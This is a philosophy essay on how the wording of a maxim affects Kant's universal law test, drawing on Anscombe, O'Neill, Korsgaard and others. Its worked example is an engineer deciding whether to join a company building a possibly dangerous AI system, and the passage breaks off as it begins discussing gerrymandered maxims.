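# How the wording of a maxim decides Kant's universal law test when someone says "someone else would take this job"

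## What does Kant's universal law test ask of someone offered a job?

Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) held that every moral duty rests on a single principle of reason, the categorical imperative, which is a command that binds people whatever they want. The first of his several formulations of it is a test of the principles people act on. Kant thought, in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), that ordinary people already use this test without having a name for it. Someone about to act asks whether she could will her principle as a law for everyone. If she could not, she may not act on it.

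Kant's universal law test applies to the principle behind an act, and one act can usually fit many principles, some of which may pass while others fail. A person who can word her principle as she likes may therefore be able to choose the verdict, unless something settles the wording beforehand. Kant's readers disagree about what settles it.

Suppose a company building advanced AI offers an engineer a job. She believes the system she would work on may cause a catastrophe, but she also expects that if she declines, someone equally able will take the job and the company will build the system anyway. Replaceability is the fact, or the belief, that if one person refuses a job, another will take it with much the same result. When the engineer decides, she has only the belief, and it may be wrong.

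Suppose too that she accepts. Her principle could be any of these:

- Wording 1 (any job): "When I need a living, I will take any available job I am qualified for, in order to support myself."
- Wording 2 (replaceable): "When a system I believe may cause catastrophe would be built anyway by someone in my place, I will help build it, in order to get the pay and the work."
- Wording 3 (safer hands): "When a post building such a system would otherwise go to someone less careful, I will take it, in order to lower the risk."
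- Wording 4 (narrowed): "When I, the person with my name, am offered this post at this company this month, I will take it, in order to get the pay and the work."

She signs the same contract under all four wordings. Wording 3 needs one extra belief, that the next candidate, however able, would be less careful than she is. Wording 2 includes the danger among the circumstances but not in the purpose, which is pay and interesting work. Wordings 1 and 4 leave the danger out.

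### The parts of a maxim

Kant calls a principle of this sort a maxim. He describes it as a "subjective principle", one that a person in fact acts on, whereas a law is a principle that every rational being ought to act on. He adds in a footnote that a maxim fits the condition of the person who has it, which often includes her ignorance or inclinations. So a maxim can rest on a false belief and still be the principle she acts on.

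Most recent writers state a maxim in the form "In circumstances C, I will do A in order to achieve purpose P." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* uses nearly the same formula, on the ground that nothing counts as human willing unless it aims at some end through some means. Millgram (2003), in *Does the Categorical Imperative Give Rise to a Contradiction in the Will?*, explains that the circumstances and the act together make up the rule that everyone follows in the imagined world, while the purpose determines what would count as the plan failing there.

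The test cannot be applied without a stated purpose. Korsgaard (1985), in *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, makes this objection to Dietrichson's earlier example of a woman who resolves to kill any baby she bears that weighs less than six pounds. Korsgaard denies that this is a properly formulated maxim, because a low birth weight does not look, even at first glance, like a reason for killing a child. The test checks whether a person's reasons are sufficient, so the maxim has to include them. By the same standard, "I will join this company" is not yet a maxim, and the engineer cannot test it until she says when she would take such a job and for what purpose.

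### The false promise

Kant says that you should act on a maxim only if "you can at the same time will that it become a universal law". He then offers a second version that is easier to imagine, in which you act as if your own will were about to turn your maxim into a law of nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following the philosophers Onora O'Neill and John Rawls, breaks this into four steps. First, you state the maxim. Second, you imagine a world in which everybody, by natural necessity, acts on it in the same circumstances. Third, you ask whether acting on the maxim is conceivable in that world. Fourth, if it is, you ask whether you could rationally will to act on it there.

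The easiest example to take through these steps is a man who needs money. He knows that nobody will lend to him unless he promises to repay by a fixed date, and that he will not be able to repay. His maxim is roughly this: when I believe I am short of money, I will borrow and promise to repay, though I know I never will, to get the money.

The borrower now imagines that everyone who believes himself short of money does the same, as if by a law of nature. Lenders in that world know about the law, so they laugh at a needy man's promise of repayment as what Kant calls "vain pretense". The borrower's plan works only if lenders take such promises seriously, and they would not if his maxim were a law. He therefore cannot coherently think of himself as succeeding by false promises in that world. This is a contradiction in conception, which happens when people cannot even think of a maxim as a law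 everyone follows, or when it cannot work as one. Because the maxim fails here, the test does not reach its fourth step.

Korsgaard distinguishes three readings of the contradiction. On the logical reading, the imagined world contains false promises of repayment but also contains no such promises, because the practice of giving and accepting them has died out. On the teleological reading, the maxim conflicts with some natural purpose, or could not be a law in a system where all purposes harmonise. Korsgaard defends the practical reading, on which the man's act would no longer get him what he wants if everyone used it for that purpose. In willing the law, he therefore wills the defeat of his own plan.

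The logical and practical readings agree about promises but disagree about acts that don't depend on a practice. Korsgaard rewrites Dietrichson's case so that a parent kills children who cry at night more than average, in order to get enough sleep. A world where every parent does this is horrible but conceivable, because killing works by the laws of nature and remains possible when it becomes common. Building an AI system seems more like killing than promising in this respect, because it depends on physics and engineering and has little to do with whether people trust one another's word. Finding a contradiction in conception in the engineer's maxim will therefore probably require the practical reading, which means knowing which purpose the maxim contains.

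Kant's argument against the false promise seems to depend on the factual claim that widespread lying destroys belief in the lie, and Millgram points out that this is often untrue. Airlines publish timetables they know they cannot keep, yet passengers go on believing them and are surprised when they miss their connections. A follower of Kant can accept that the premise is empirical and let the moral conclusions change with people's psychology, which would have the odd result that false promises become more acceptable as lenders become more gullible. Or he can say that the imagined lenders reason as they should, and that a rational person stops believing once the practice of lying is obvious. Millgram leans toward the second answer as the more Kantian, and it seems the better one, though it means that people in the imagined world reason better than real people do.

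The test is also easy to confuse with the questions of whether an act is prudent and whether the imagined world would be a bad place to live. Kant grants that a false promise can sometimes benefit the person who makes it, and that working out whether it will takes foresight about lost trust and later trouble. He treats this as a separate inquiry. The utilitarian John Stuart Mill charged that Kant never finds a contradiction and shows only that universal immorality would have consequences nobody would choose. Korsgaard answers that the test cannot work this way, because building an aversion to bad consequences into the definition of a rational will assumes the link between reason and morality that Kant was trying to prove. Millgram draws the uncomfortable corollary that courses of action with awful consequences can pass the test.

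The engineer therefore cannot conclude that her maxim fails just because a terrible catastrophe would follow if everyone accepted such posts. She has to say what the catastrophe would contradict. It might be the purpose in her maxim, or something that any human agent is bound to will, whatever the maxim contains. Kant also gives an example of the second kind.

### Refusing all help

A man who is doing well sees other people struggling with hardships he could easily relieve, and he thinks this is no concern of his. He will not steal from them or envy them, but he will not help them.

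Kant concedes that this could be a law of nature. The human race would survive under it, perhaps more comfortably than it does now, when people praise sympathy and then cheat each other where they can. So the maxim passes the third step, but it fails the fourth because the man may one day need other people's help, and by willing this law he would have robbed himself of any hope of getting it. This is a contradiction in will, which means that the maxim could be a law for everyone but a rational agent could not consistently will it to be one.

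On the reading that Rawls and his students developed, as Millgram sets it out, even a man tough enough to have no preference for being helped cannot will a world without help. To be an agent is to set ends and pursue them. Nobody knows now what all of her later ends will be, but human beings regularly take up projects they cannot finish alone, and they often need help they could not have arranged in advance. Moving a kitchen table takes a second person, for example, and someone who is lost has to ask a stranger. A world without help would frustrate agency so routinely that no one with a stake in her own agency could will it. The test is whether a person can will the law, not whether he does, so a man cannot exempt himself by swearing never to ask anybody for anything.

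The argument depends on facts about human beings. As Millgram notes, creatures strong and skilled enough to meet all their own ends could will a world without help. The argument can still be applied to an engineer, but the fourth step uses general knowledge of what human lives are like.

If the engineer's maxim fails, the stage at which it fails affects what she owes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, failure in conception yields a perfect duty, which allows no exceptions for the sake of inclination, such as the duty never to make a false promise. Failure in will yields an imperfect duty to adopt an end and act on it sometimes and to some extent. For example, a person may not adopt a policy of never helping others, but has a good deal of latitude about whom to help and when.

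Kleingeld (2023), in *A Defense and Development of the Volitional Self-Contradiction Interpretation*, argues that Kant's universal law test is a single test that a maxim can fail at either of two stages, although philosophers commonly speak of two tests. Similarly, a learner who cannot start the engine fails the driving test, not a separate engine-starting test. Kleingeld bases her argument on the words "at the same time" in Kant's formula. She takes them to mean that a person must be able to will to act on the maxim and simultaneously will it as a law. Someone who makes a false promise cannot do both, because the law would make his own plan impossible.

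### Wording in Kant's own examples

Kant never states the maxim of the man who refuses to help. Kleingeld had earlier proposed a long version, in which the man will never help others but wants their help when he needs it for his own ends. This maxim plainly conflicts with itself as a universal law, because if nobody helps others, he can't get the help he wants. Her critics preferred a short version, in which the man simply never helps people in need. Because this version leaves out his wish for help, Kleingeld needs a further premise to find a contradiction, namely that human beings necessarily will the means to their actual and possible future ends. With that premise, the short version also fails.

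Kant also words the maxim of the false promise in more than one way. In the first section of the *Groundwork*, the man's maxim is to get out of a difficulty by making an untruthful promise. In the second section, it is about borrowing money when in financial distress. Kant doesn't mention the change, and he didn't need to, because both versions fail for the same reason.

In these examples, changing the wording changes the argument but not the verdict. The same may not hold for the engineer. Kant was confident that a person "inexperienced in regard to the course of the world" could find out her duty by asking whether she can will her maxim as a law. The engineer can ask that question too, but she first has to state her maxim, and this is the difficult step. Timmons, in *Decision Procedures, Moral Criteria, and the Problem of Relevant Descriptions*, traces the difficulty to the many ways in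 which a person can conceive of her circumstances and her act, each of which gives a different maxim for the same deed. Elizabeth Anscombe turned it into an objection to Kant's whole procedure. The engineer has to decide which of the four wordings to test.

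## Why can one job offer both pass and fail the test?

In *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958), the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe argued that Kant's rule about maxims is "useless without stipulations" that settle which descriptions of an action are relevant. In her view, Kant was so strict about lying that he never thought of giving a lie any fuller description that might matter morally, for example "a lie in such-and-such circumstances".

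Philosophers now call the objection the problem of relevant descriptions. Many descriptions are true of any act, and the relevant description is the one people ought to use when assessing it morally. Anscombe thought Mill was open to the objection too, since people can redescribe murder and theft as easily as lying.

Her remark about Kant seems unfair. The borrower's maxim in the *Groundwork* includes his shortage of money and his belief that he will never repay, so Kant did describe a lie as one told in certain circumstances. But her objection doesn't depend on that remark, because Kant doesn't explain there why those details belong in the maxim and others, such as how rich the lender is or whether the borrower has a sick child, do not.

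### One act, many descriptions

The objection rests on a view of action that Anscombe had worked out the year before in *Intention* (1957). A man sawing a plank may also be sawing oak, sawing one of Smith's planks and making a lot of sawdust. These are all true descriptions of one action. He may know that he is sawing a plank without knowing that it is Smith's.

Her best-known example is a man who pumps water into the cistern that supplies a house. Someone has contaminated the source with a slow poison, whose effects nobody notices until it is too late for a cure. Party chiefs who control a great state and are exterminating the Jews live in the house with their families. The poisoner has calculated that if the chiefs die, good men will come to power, and he has told the man at the pump all of this.

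The man at the pump is moving his arm up and down, contracting certain muscles, pumping water, filling the cistern and poisoning the household. He is also casting a face-like shadow on a rockery and beating out a rhythm with the clicks of the pump. Speaks (2004) explains in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* that, on Anscombe's view, when a man does one of these things by doing another, he performs a single action under a series of descriptions.

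Anscombe puts the descriptions in order by asking the man "Why?" In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention*, he is moving his arm because he is pumping water, and pumping water because he is replenishing the house's supply. Each answer describes the same act more broadly. Asked why he is beating out that rhythm, he will say he did not know he was, so he is not doing it intentionally. The method depends on the man knowing his own reasons, but Speaks objects that self-deceived people act intentionally while holding false beliefs about why.

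O'Neill (2004) points out in *Modern moral philosophy and the problem of relevant descriptions* that these descriptions differ in moral importance. An important one is easy to leave out. O'Neill's own retelling ends with the man "dispatching a group of war criminals". *Anscombe's Intention*, a teaching page from the University of Notre Dame's God and the Good Life, has him poisoning "a houseful of murderous Nazis". Neither description mentions the families, and a reader who remembered them might judge the man differently.

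The engineer's act also has many descriptions. She is moving a pen, signing a contract, taking a job, earning a living and agreeing to help build a system that she believes may cause a catastrophe. If a friend asks why she is signing, she can explain without mentioning the danger. She can say that she wants the job and, if he asks why, that she wants the pay and the interesting work.

The friend might then ask why she is helping to build something so dangerous. She can't reply that she didn't know. She could reply that she doesn't care about the danger and is only doing her job. Anscombe considers almost the same reply from the man at the pump, who knows about the poison but says he didn't care about it and was only doing his "job of pumping". By Anscombe's criterion, this answer would not make the poisoning intentional. Anscombe then asks whether a man can determine his intentions just by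 saying what they are.

Even if the engineer's answers are honest, they show only which descriptions she acts under intentionally, not which description matters for judging her. O'Neill lists other candidates, including descriptions that stand out to other people and descriptions that nobody has noticed.

The engineer also cannot draw up a complete list of descriptions and test them all. Anscombe gives the example of a grocer who has potatoes carted to her house and left there. Normally, he has then supplied her with potatoes and she owes him money, but if the potatoes were a gift, she owes him nothing. Anscombe argues that no theory can provide for every exception, because someone can always imagine a further context that changes what the facts amount to. Similarly, writing code at the company would normally count as helping to build the system, but if the engineer had joined to collect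 evidence for a regulator, someone might describe the same work quite differently.

O'Neill states the logical difficulty more exactly in *The problem of relevant act descriptions* (2013), a chapter of her book *Acting on Principle*. An act falls under every principle that combines a true description of the agent with a true description of the act. If three descriptions are true of the engineer and four are true of what she does, her act falls under twelve principles, even before we add any purpose. If each act fell under only one principle, a test of principles would also be a test of acts. Because her act falls under many, the test can guide her only if all of them pass or all of them fail, unless she has some way to pick out the relevant one.

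### First verdicts on the four wordings

Unlike Kant's two versions of the false promise, the engineer's four wordings do not all seem to get the same verdict. The verdicts below are provisional, especially those for Wordings 2 and 3, because they depend on what would happen if everyone acted on those wordings.

| Wording | First verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (any job) | Passes | Everyone can take work she is qualified for, and each person can still support herself |
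| 2 (replaceable) | Passes in conception, may fail in will | Companies would still pay people to build the system, but a rational agent may be unable to will a world where nobody in this position refuses |
| 3 (safer hands) | Probably passes | If more careful people always took such posts, the risk would probably fall |
| 4 (narrowed) | Passes | Only one person is ever in these circumstances, so making the maxim a law changes almost nothing |

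By these verdicts, the engineer is permitted to sign the same contract under Wording 1, 3 or 4, but perhaps not under Wording 2.

A Kantian could accept that one job offer can both pass and fail, because the test applies to maxims, and two people can do the same thing, one on a good principle and the other on a bad one. But the engineer is applying the test before she acts, when Wordings 1, 2 and 4 all fit her situation and purposes. Wording 3 may fit them too, and Kant's formula does not determine which one she should test.

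### "Any available job"

Wording 1, which looks like the most innocent of the four, passes only because readers take "any available job" to mean "any permissible job". They think of baking, nursing or accountancy, but the wording doesn't exclude impermissible jobs. A good shot who needs money and hears that a gang is looking for a killer has found an available job he is qualified for. If Wording 1, read literally, were a law, everyone who needed a living and could do that job would take it when it came up.

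This world may not involve a contradiction in conception. Killing still works when it is common, as Korsgaard's example of the parent showed, and the killers would still earn a living.

The test for contradiction in will is harder to pass. In the imagined world, no needy and capable person would turn down a job as a killer, so people with enough money could hire one whenever such a person was available. If a rational agent cannot will a world without help, it is hard to see how she could will this one, where a hired killer may end her agency. A defender of the maxim could reply that police work would also be available, and that enough needy people might take it to keep murder rare. This reply makes the failure less certain, but it is still doubtful that anyone could will such a law.

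If Wording 1, read literally, fails the test, then a baker who takes a job in a bakery on this maxim fails too, although there is nothing wrong with baking. A strict Kantian could say that her principle is bad if she would have taken any job, including the killer's. That seems right, but most bakers would have refused the killer's job, so the literal wording does not state their principle.

Adding the missing word "permissible" gives the maxim "When I need a living, I will take any permissible job I am qualified for, in order to support myself." This version passes easily, but it doesn't help the engineer find out whether she may work at the AI company, because she must already know that to tell whether the maxim covers the job.

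### Too broad, too narrow, or silent

Wording 1 is too broad because it covers jobs that differ morally, so a single verdict on it will mislead some people who rely on it. Wording 4 is so narrow that the situation it describes will occur only once, and the engineer learns almost nothing by imagining that everyone in that situation does the same.

Both wordings also omit the danger, which is a separate fault. A wording can mention the danger and still be too broad. For example, "When a company building a dangerous system offers me a post, I will take it, in order to get the pay" covers both the canteen cook and the inspector whose job is to shut the system down. Adding detail also doesn't necessarily fix an omission, as Wording 4 shows.

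These faults can cause errors in both directions. A false positive is a wrong maxim that passes the test. Suppose the gunman's maxim is "When I, the person with my name, am offered this sum this week to shoot this man, I will do it, in order to pay my rent." Nobody else is ever in his circumstances, so his plan works as well in the imagined world as in this one. He also seems able to will this law, since it leads nobody else to kill anyone, so the test permits the contract killing.

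A false negative is an innocent maxim that the test rejects. Suppose a man decides, "When I look for work, I will take a night shift, in order to travel on empty trains." If everyone looking for work did this, the night trains would fill up and he would not get what he wanted. On Korsgaard's practical reading, his maxim fails in conception, just as the false promise does. But he is doing nothing wrong, and nobody has a duty to avoid night shifts.

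The man on the night shift could probably avoid this result by adding a condition, such as "as long as few other people want to work at night". That seems a fair correction because his plan depends on that condition. The gunman also added conditions, but his look like a trick. Most people can see the difference, but Kant's formula contains no explanation of it.

### What the objection comes to

Anscombe presented the problem as a fault in Kant and Mill, but O'Neill argues that if it is a problem, it affects every approach to ethics except a radical view that claims to judge particular cases without describing them. Anscombe herself defended what she called the Hebrew-Christian ethic, which forbids certain acts "simply in virtue of their description as such-and-such identifiable kinds of action". Its followers also have to know which description of an act to use.

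Anscombe did not think that all true descriptions were equally good. When Oxford proposed to give President Truman an honorary degree, she wrote a pamphlet against it, which God and the Good Life reprints in part. In it, she argued that choosing to kill the innocent as a means to an end is always murder, and that Truman had done this at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. She complained that people now talk with horror of killing rather than of murder. For her, the fault in Kant's rule is that it does not identify the right descriptions.

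O'Neill presumes Anscombe would explain the difference by saying that the older ethic has an adequate account of action and intention, which modern moral philosophy lacks. O'Neill thinks Anscombe asserts this without establishing it. The criticism seems fair, but it does not solve the problem for Kant, because an ethic that forbids murder and treachery at least gives people particular descriptions to look for, whereas someone can put any description she likes through the universal law test.

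O'Neill also suggests why Anscombe thought the problem pushes modern moral philosophy toward judging acts by their consequences. If nothing determines which description of an act counts, nobody can judge it by the kind of act it is, so people judge it by its expected results instead. The engineer would then ask only how much likelier a catastrophe becomes if she signs, not what kind of thing she is helping to do. If someone equally able would take the job in her place, the answer might be "hardly at all".

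Philosophers have written a good deal about the objection but disagree about what it is. Schumski (2017), in *The Problem of Relevant Descriptions and the Scope of Moral Principles*, tries to clear up several misunderstandings before looking for an answer. In her view, the formula of universal law seems to need an account of moral sensibility, roughly the capacity to notice what matters morally in a situation, but this account must not make the formula unnecessary.

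This second requirement makes the problem harder than it first appears. Kant could accept that acts have many descriptions and still keep his test. He could also answer that dishonest people who word their maxims to suit themselves are not testing their real maxims, but an honest engineer would still have to decide whether the danger belongs in hers. If Kant had only left out a list of relevant features, one of his followers could write it.

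Suppose someone writes the list, and one item is "whether the work may cause a catastrophe". The engineer can reasonably ask why this is on the list when the colour of the office is not. If there is no reason, the verdict depends on an arbitrary list. If the reason is that the danger counts morally against taking the job, she already knows much of what she hoped to learn from the test. Adding "permissible" to Wording 1 is an extreme case, because the word already sorts the jobs correctly and the test adds nothing. Schumski concludes that no account of moral sensibility can meet both requirements, and traces the difficulty to a common assumption about what makes a principle universal.

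## Is the relevant description the one the agent acts on?

If the engineer's own maxim determined which description to test, nobody would need a list of morally relevant features. O'Neill held that it does in the first edition of *Acting on Principle* (1975). In a passage Timmons quotes, she argues that Kant's test includes "an explicit solution to the problem of relevant descriptions". Anscombe wanted a stipulation about which description to use, and O'Neill finds one in the word "maxim", which refers to the principle on which the person acts or proposes to act.

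On O'Neill's reading of Kant, the engineer tests the principle she proposes to act on, and doesn't have to test the many others her act may fall under. The everyday question "What if everyone did that?" doesn't specify which description of the act to use. Someone who asks it about the engineer has to decide what "that" means, and could choose signing a contract, earning a living or endangering the public.

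### The intention behind the signature

O'Neill knew the objection well, because Anscombe had been her tutor at Oxford. In her introduction to the second edition of *Acting on Principle*, she recalls that she had reservations about Anscombe's conclusions but was deeply influenced by her account of act descriptions. Like Anscombe, O'Neill thought that principles, and the descriptions in them, guide people by shaping what they do, much as a recipe shapes a dish.

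If that is right, some true descriptions of an action are more relevant than others. The engineer's pen scratches as she signs, but the sound has no influence on what she does. She reads the salary clause twice and gives notice to her old employer because she expects well-paid and interesting work.

The answer depends on a close tie between maxims and intentions. O'Neill opens her solution in *Acting on Principle* with a section on maxims, ends and intentions. Timmons explains that a maxim represents a person's intention, and therefore how she sees her circumstances and her action, rightly or wrongly.

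O'Neill relies on the universal law formula alone, although Kant also wrote about treating people as ends and about autonomy. She defends this choice in the chapter *A solution to the problem of relevant descriptions*. She considers the formula's formality a merit because the implications of a formal rule are easier to work out, although many readers think the formula is too formal to yield anything. If it does lead nowhere, we should at least be able to show that precisely.

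On this account, the engineer has to find out which of the four wordings, if any, is her maxim, rather than choose one. Wording 1 (any job) probably isn't, because there are jobs she would refuse. Wording 4 (narrowed) isn't if she would have accepted the same offer a month later. Wording 3 (safer hands) is her maxim only if she is taking the job to lower the risk. If she is taking it for the pay and the work, and is willing to partly because someone else would build the system anyway, her maxim is close to Wording 2 (replaceable), which seemed the most likely to fail the test.

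Testing only the maxim the agent acts on improves on where Anscombe left the problem. The engineer can no longer get four verdicts by wording her maxim in four ways, because at most one of those wordings states the principle she is acting on.

The agent's maxim determines what she must test, but a principle does not pass the universal law test just because it is someone's own. O'Neill (2020), in *'What Ought We Do?' And Other Questions*, mocks people who appeal to "my values" as if that justified anything, and borrows Groucho Marx's joke about a man who has other principles if you don't like these.

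### Underlying principles

People usually have many intentions at once. The engineer intends to sign today, start in March, work on a particular part of the system and pay off a loan. If each of these counts as a maxim, she has to test them all, and some innocent ones will fail, just as the plan to take a night shift in order to ride empty trains failed.

In *Consistency in action* (1990, first published in 1985), O'Neill changed her earlier view of what a maxim is. She contrasts Kant's test, which depends on formal features of agents and their intentions, with rules that depend on what people want. Under those rules, any kind of act could become acceptable if human desires changed enough.

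On the later view, the intentions that matter are the fundamental ones. As Timmons summarises it, maxims describe a person's action and circumstances in fairly general terms and guide her in adopting more specific intentions in a particular setting. Someone whose principle is to be punctual may intend to catch the 8:15 train. When the train is cancelled, she drops that intention and calls a taxi, but keeps her principle.

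The later view handles the night shift case well. The man's underlying principle is probably to avoid crowds when he can, and the night shift is only his way of doing so this year. He can easily will that everyone follow that principle, because people would then spread out and the trains would be emptier.

The later view makes more difference to the engineer. Her intention to accept this post, under the same contract, could serve quite different principles. She might put her career before other people's safety whenever the two conflict, or she might be trying to reduce a danger that she thinks nobody else there takes seriously. An engineer with the careerist principle might also turn the post down because a rival company had offered her more, and her refusal would then be no more to her credit than her acceptance.

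O'Neill also requires the specific intentions a person adopts in acting on a maxim to be consistent with each other. The engineer can use this requirement to check her own account of herself. If she claims to be joining to lower the risk, but also intends to avoid the dull safety work and never annoy her manager, her intentions don't fit the maxim she claims.

Suppose her principle really is "When my career and other people's safety conflict, I will put my career first, in order to get ahead." O'Neill's 2020 essay suggests how it might fail. She argues that principles of injury, coercion and deception cannot be principles for everyone, because becoming a victim of them makes a person unable to act on them. For example, slaves cannot enslave others, and murder victims cannot commit murder.

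O'Neill's argument doesn't imply that chess is wrong, even though the loser of a game can't win it, because the argument concerns principles that damage people's capacity to act, and a beaten player can play again. The argument applies less clearly to the careerist, since putting other people at risk is not quite the same as injuring them, and on most occasions nobody would be hurt. But if she risks a catastrophe, the people it killed could no longer put their careers first or do anything else, so her principle probably fails.

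The later view has a weakness because people have principles at many levels. Timmons objects that maxims can be more or less general and that it isn't clear how to settle on the right level. The engineer may be guided by three principles at once: to take interesting work when she can get it, to put her career before other people's safety, and on the whole to do what suits her. The most general also covers her choice of lunch, so if it failed the test, she would learn little about this job. The narrowest, about interesting work, doesn't mention safety. In 1975 O'Neill's answer was to test the principle the agent acts on, but the later view makes it harder to know which principle that is.

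In her introduction to the second edition, O'Neill thinks she would no longer treat the structure of maxims in as austere and formal a way as she did in her early account, though she still sees the advantages of doing so.

### No finished act to describe

The engineer has not signed anything yet, and O'Neill came to think this important. Her 2004 essay on Anscombe, reprinted in 2018, takes up Kant's distinction between two ways of judging. In determining judgement, a person already has a concept and asks whether it applies, as when she sees a bird and checks whether it is a chaffinch. In reflecting judgement, she has only the bird and tries to work out what sort it is.

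Philosophers who look for the relevant description of an act are using something like reflecting judgement, because they start with an act and ask what kind of act it is. This works for Anscombe's man at the pump, who is already pumping, but someone who is still deciding what to do has no act yet to describe.

O'Neill gives a legal example in a comment on the powers of judges, the Judicial Power Project's *Past, Present and Future*. A judge who reaches a verdict applies the law to what someone has done, but when she passes sentence, she is shaping something that has not happened yet. O'Neill calls sentencing a practical judgement, and the engineer's decision is the same kind of judgement.

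Principles can never fully determine which job to take. O'Neill writes in the abstract of *Normativity and Practical Judgement* (2007) that norms are indeterminate, while acts are particular and determinate. Thousands of jobs would satisfy the principle "support yourself", for example. On some accounts, judgement is just picking blindly among the ways of following a norm. O'Neill thinks it can be reasoned, because the agent looks for an act that satisfies several norms at once.

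A review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* of Onora O'Neill's 2018 collection, *From Principles to Practice*, reports her example of someone deciding whether to buy margarine. The shopper thinks about what she can afford and what her spouse likes to eat, and takes it for granted that she won't steal the margarine or assault the shopkeeper. Together these considerations rule out a great deal, though they may leave more than one acceptable purchase. The reviewer considers this a significant new contribution to thinking about how to put Kant's moral philosophy into practice.

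The engineer can approach the offer in the same way. She needs to support herself, she must not deceive the company, and she must not injure other people or systematically refuse to help them. Deceiving the company about why she is joining so that she can slow the project down might serve safety, but it would be dishonest. Accepting without mentioning the danger is honest only if nobody has asked her about it. She might take a different post at the company, accept on condition that she can report her concerns to someone outside it, or decline and look elsewhere. Because she can choose among several jobs and ways of taking them, the question of how to describe "taking the job" becomes less pressing.

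O'Neill had long suspected that people cannot simply list their options. As a graduate student at Harvard, she joined a seminar in which the philosopher Robert Nozick worked through a textbook on games and decisions. The models of rational choice beguiled her at first, but after a few months she concluded that Anscombe's worry applied to them too, because they assume that someone can list every option, and each option needs a description.

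This late account improves the advice to the engineer, but it doesn't remove the problem of relevant descriptions. She has not acted yet, but the company has already made its offer and she already believes the system is dangerous. These circumstances are part of her maxim, and to describe them she has to judge an existing situation. O'Neill grants that Kant needs an account of how people judge the nature of cases. And if the company wants an answer by Friday on fixed terms, the engineer's only choice is again whether to sign.

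O'Neill speaks of "enacting" principles instead of applying them, and relies on a difference between two German words that Kant uses. The reviewer also doubts this move, finding neither the textual difference nor the philosophical one easy to see. The reviewer adds that people who judge by reading a situation closely include their own proposed act in the situation, and ask how they would regard themselves afterwards. The engineer can likewise picture herself signing, but the imagined signature can be described in as many ways as a real one.

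### The worker who never thought about the risk

Suppose the company also makes an offer to a man who has never wondered whether the system is dangerous. His maxim is "When a company offers me well-paid work that I enjoy, I will take it, in order to support myself and do that work." He really does act on this maxim, and he isn't hiding anything. It seems to pass the universal law test as easily as any ordinary maxim about earning a living.

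On O'Neill's 1975 account, the second engineer has tested the right principle and may sign. The first engineer, who has thought about the danger, might find that she is not allowed to sign. Apparently she would have been allowed to if she had thought less about the danger, and a moral test should not reward people for thinking less.

On the later account, some workers of this kind fail the test. One might change the subject whenever a friend mentions the risk, and might have done the same in his last job when someone mentioned a fault in the brakes. His underlying principle may then be "To keep my job, I will not ask what my work could do to other people when the answer might put my job at risk." He relies every day on pharmacists, bridge builders and electricians who do ask. He could hardly will a world in which none of them did, for much the same reason that the man in Kant's example cannot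 will a world in which nobody helps others.

But a person can fail to think about something without having a policy of not thinking about it. A recent graduate who has never come across the idea that such a system could cause a catastrophe has no hidden principle for the test to reject. The Kantian philosopher Barbara Herman would answer that people need some moral training before they can use the test, but then the solution lies outside the maxim.

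People can also be wrong about which maxim they have. The first engineer may sincerely believe that she is acting on Wording 3 and joining to make the system safer, when in fact she is joining for the salary and her concern for safety makes her comfortable doing so. On O'Neill's answer, the relevant principle is the one the engineer actually acts on, but she can test only the one she thinks she acts on. Kant conceded in the *Groundwork* that even strenuous self-examination never fully uncovers a person's secret motives.

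A self-deceived person may know all about the danger and still be mistaken about herself. The graduate's problem is different, because he may know his own maxim well but be ignorant of the world. In either case, a maxim can pass the universal law test even though the person should not sign.

### Deciding rightly

Timmons argues that if people test their actual maxims, which may contain ignorance, bias and self-deception, they can learn only whether their acts are subjectively right, not whether they are objectively right. He calls an act objectively right if it is right regardless of what anyone believes about it. An act is weakly subjectively right if the agent honestly believes that it is objectively right, and strongly subjectively right if she also holds that belief rationally.

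The graduate's decision is weakly subjectively right, assuming he would honestly say, if asked, that nothing is wrong with the job. Whether it is also strongly subjectively right depends on whether he had reason to look into the danger. If the company's own staff had publicly warned about it and he had read the warnings, it would be hard to call his easy conscience rational. Neither verdict shows whether he ought to be building the system.

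O'Neill accepted much of this in 1975. She distinguished contexts of action, where a person decides what to do, from contexts of assessment, where someone judges an act from an idealised point of view. She argued that Kant's theory gives adequate guidance in contexts of action, because "Agents cannot do better than to act on carefully vetted maxims." It shows people "how to decide rightly rather than whether actions are right". She admitted that this was a considerable retreat from what a theory of right action normally promises, but she had considered several proposals for identifying objectively relevant descriptions and found none acceptable.

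There is a good case for the retreat, because nobody can act on facts she doesn't have. If the engineer has good evidence that someone else would take the job, and it later turns out that nobody would have, it seems unfair to say that she reasoned badly. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, O'Neill argues that utilitarians are no better placed than Kantians when they have to decide, because no actual person can list all her options or foresee most of their consequences.

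The comparison works only for guidance, though. Timmons, following the philosopher David Lyons, notes that an act's utility does not depend on how anyone describes it. A utilitarian can therefore hold that there is a fact about whether the engineer should sign, even if the engineer can't discover it. On O'Neill's 1975 account, the universal law test does not supply such a fact. A regulator who wanted to know whether anyone should do this work would learn from the test only what each employee could conclude from her own maxim.

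Timmons objects most strongly to the word "vetted". O'Neill suggests that agents should do what they can to keep ignorance, bias and self-deception out of their maxims. Timmons replies that not all ignorance matters. The engineer needs to know about the danger, but she doesn't need to know what is happening in her nerves as she signs. To vet her maxim, she must already be able to tell which gaps in her knowledge are morally important, and that requires the account of objective relevance that O'Neill despaired of finding. Timmons looks for that account in another of Kant's formulations.

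O'Neill's later work supports a better reply than the one she gave in 1975. If the test shows that nobody may act on a principle of injury or deception, anyone about to act has a reason to find out whether she would be injuring or deceiving someone. The engineer would then know what to check without needing a separate list of what matters. The graduate would know too, if he had asked which principles his act must satisfy and not only what he intended.

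This reply takes the danger into account, but it doesn't settle how to describe the engineer's part in it. She knows that she must not injure people, but she also believes that someone else would take the job if she didn't. Whether joining the project would count as endangering anyone again depends on how we describe her act.

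## What stops someone from narrowing a maxim until it passes?

Someone who wants the universal law test to permit an act can keep adding details to her maxim until it passes. Wording 4 (narrowed), for example, applies only to the person with the engineer's name, at this company and in this month, so making it a law changes almost nothing.

A maxim is gerrymandered when the agent chooses its details so that it passes the test. The word comes from politicians who redraw voting districts to win them.

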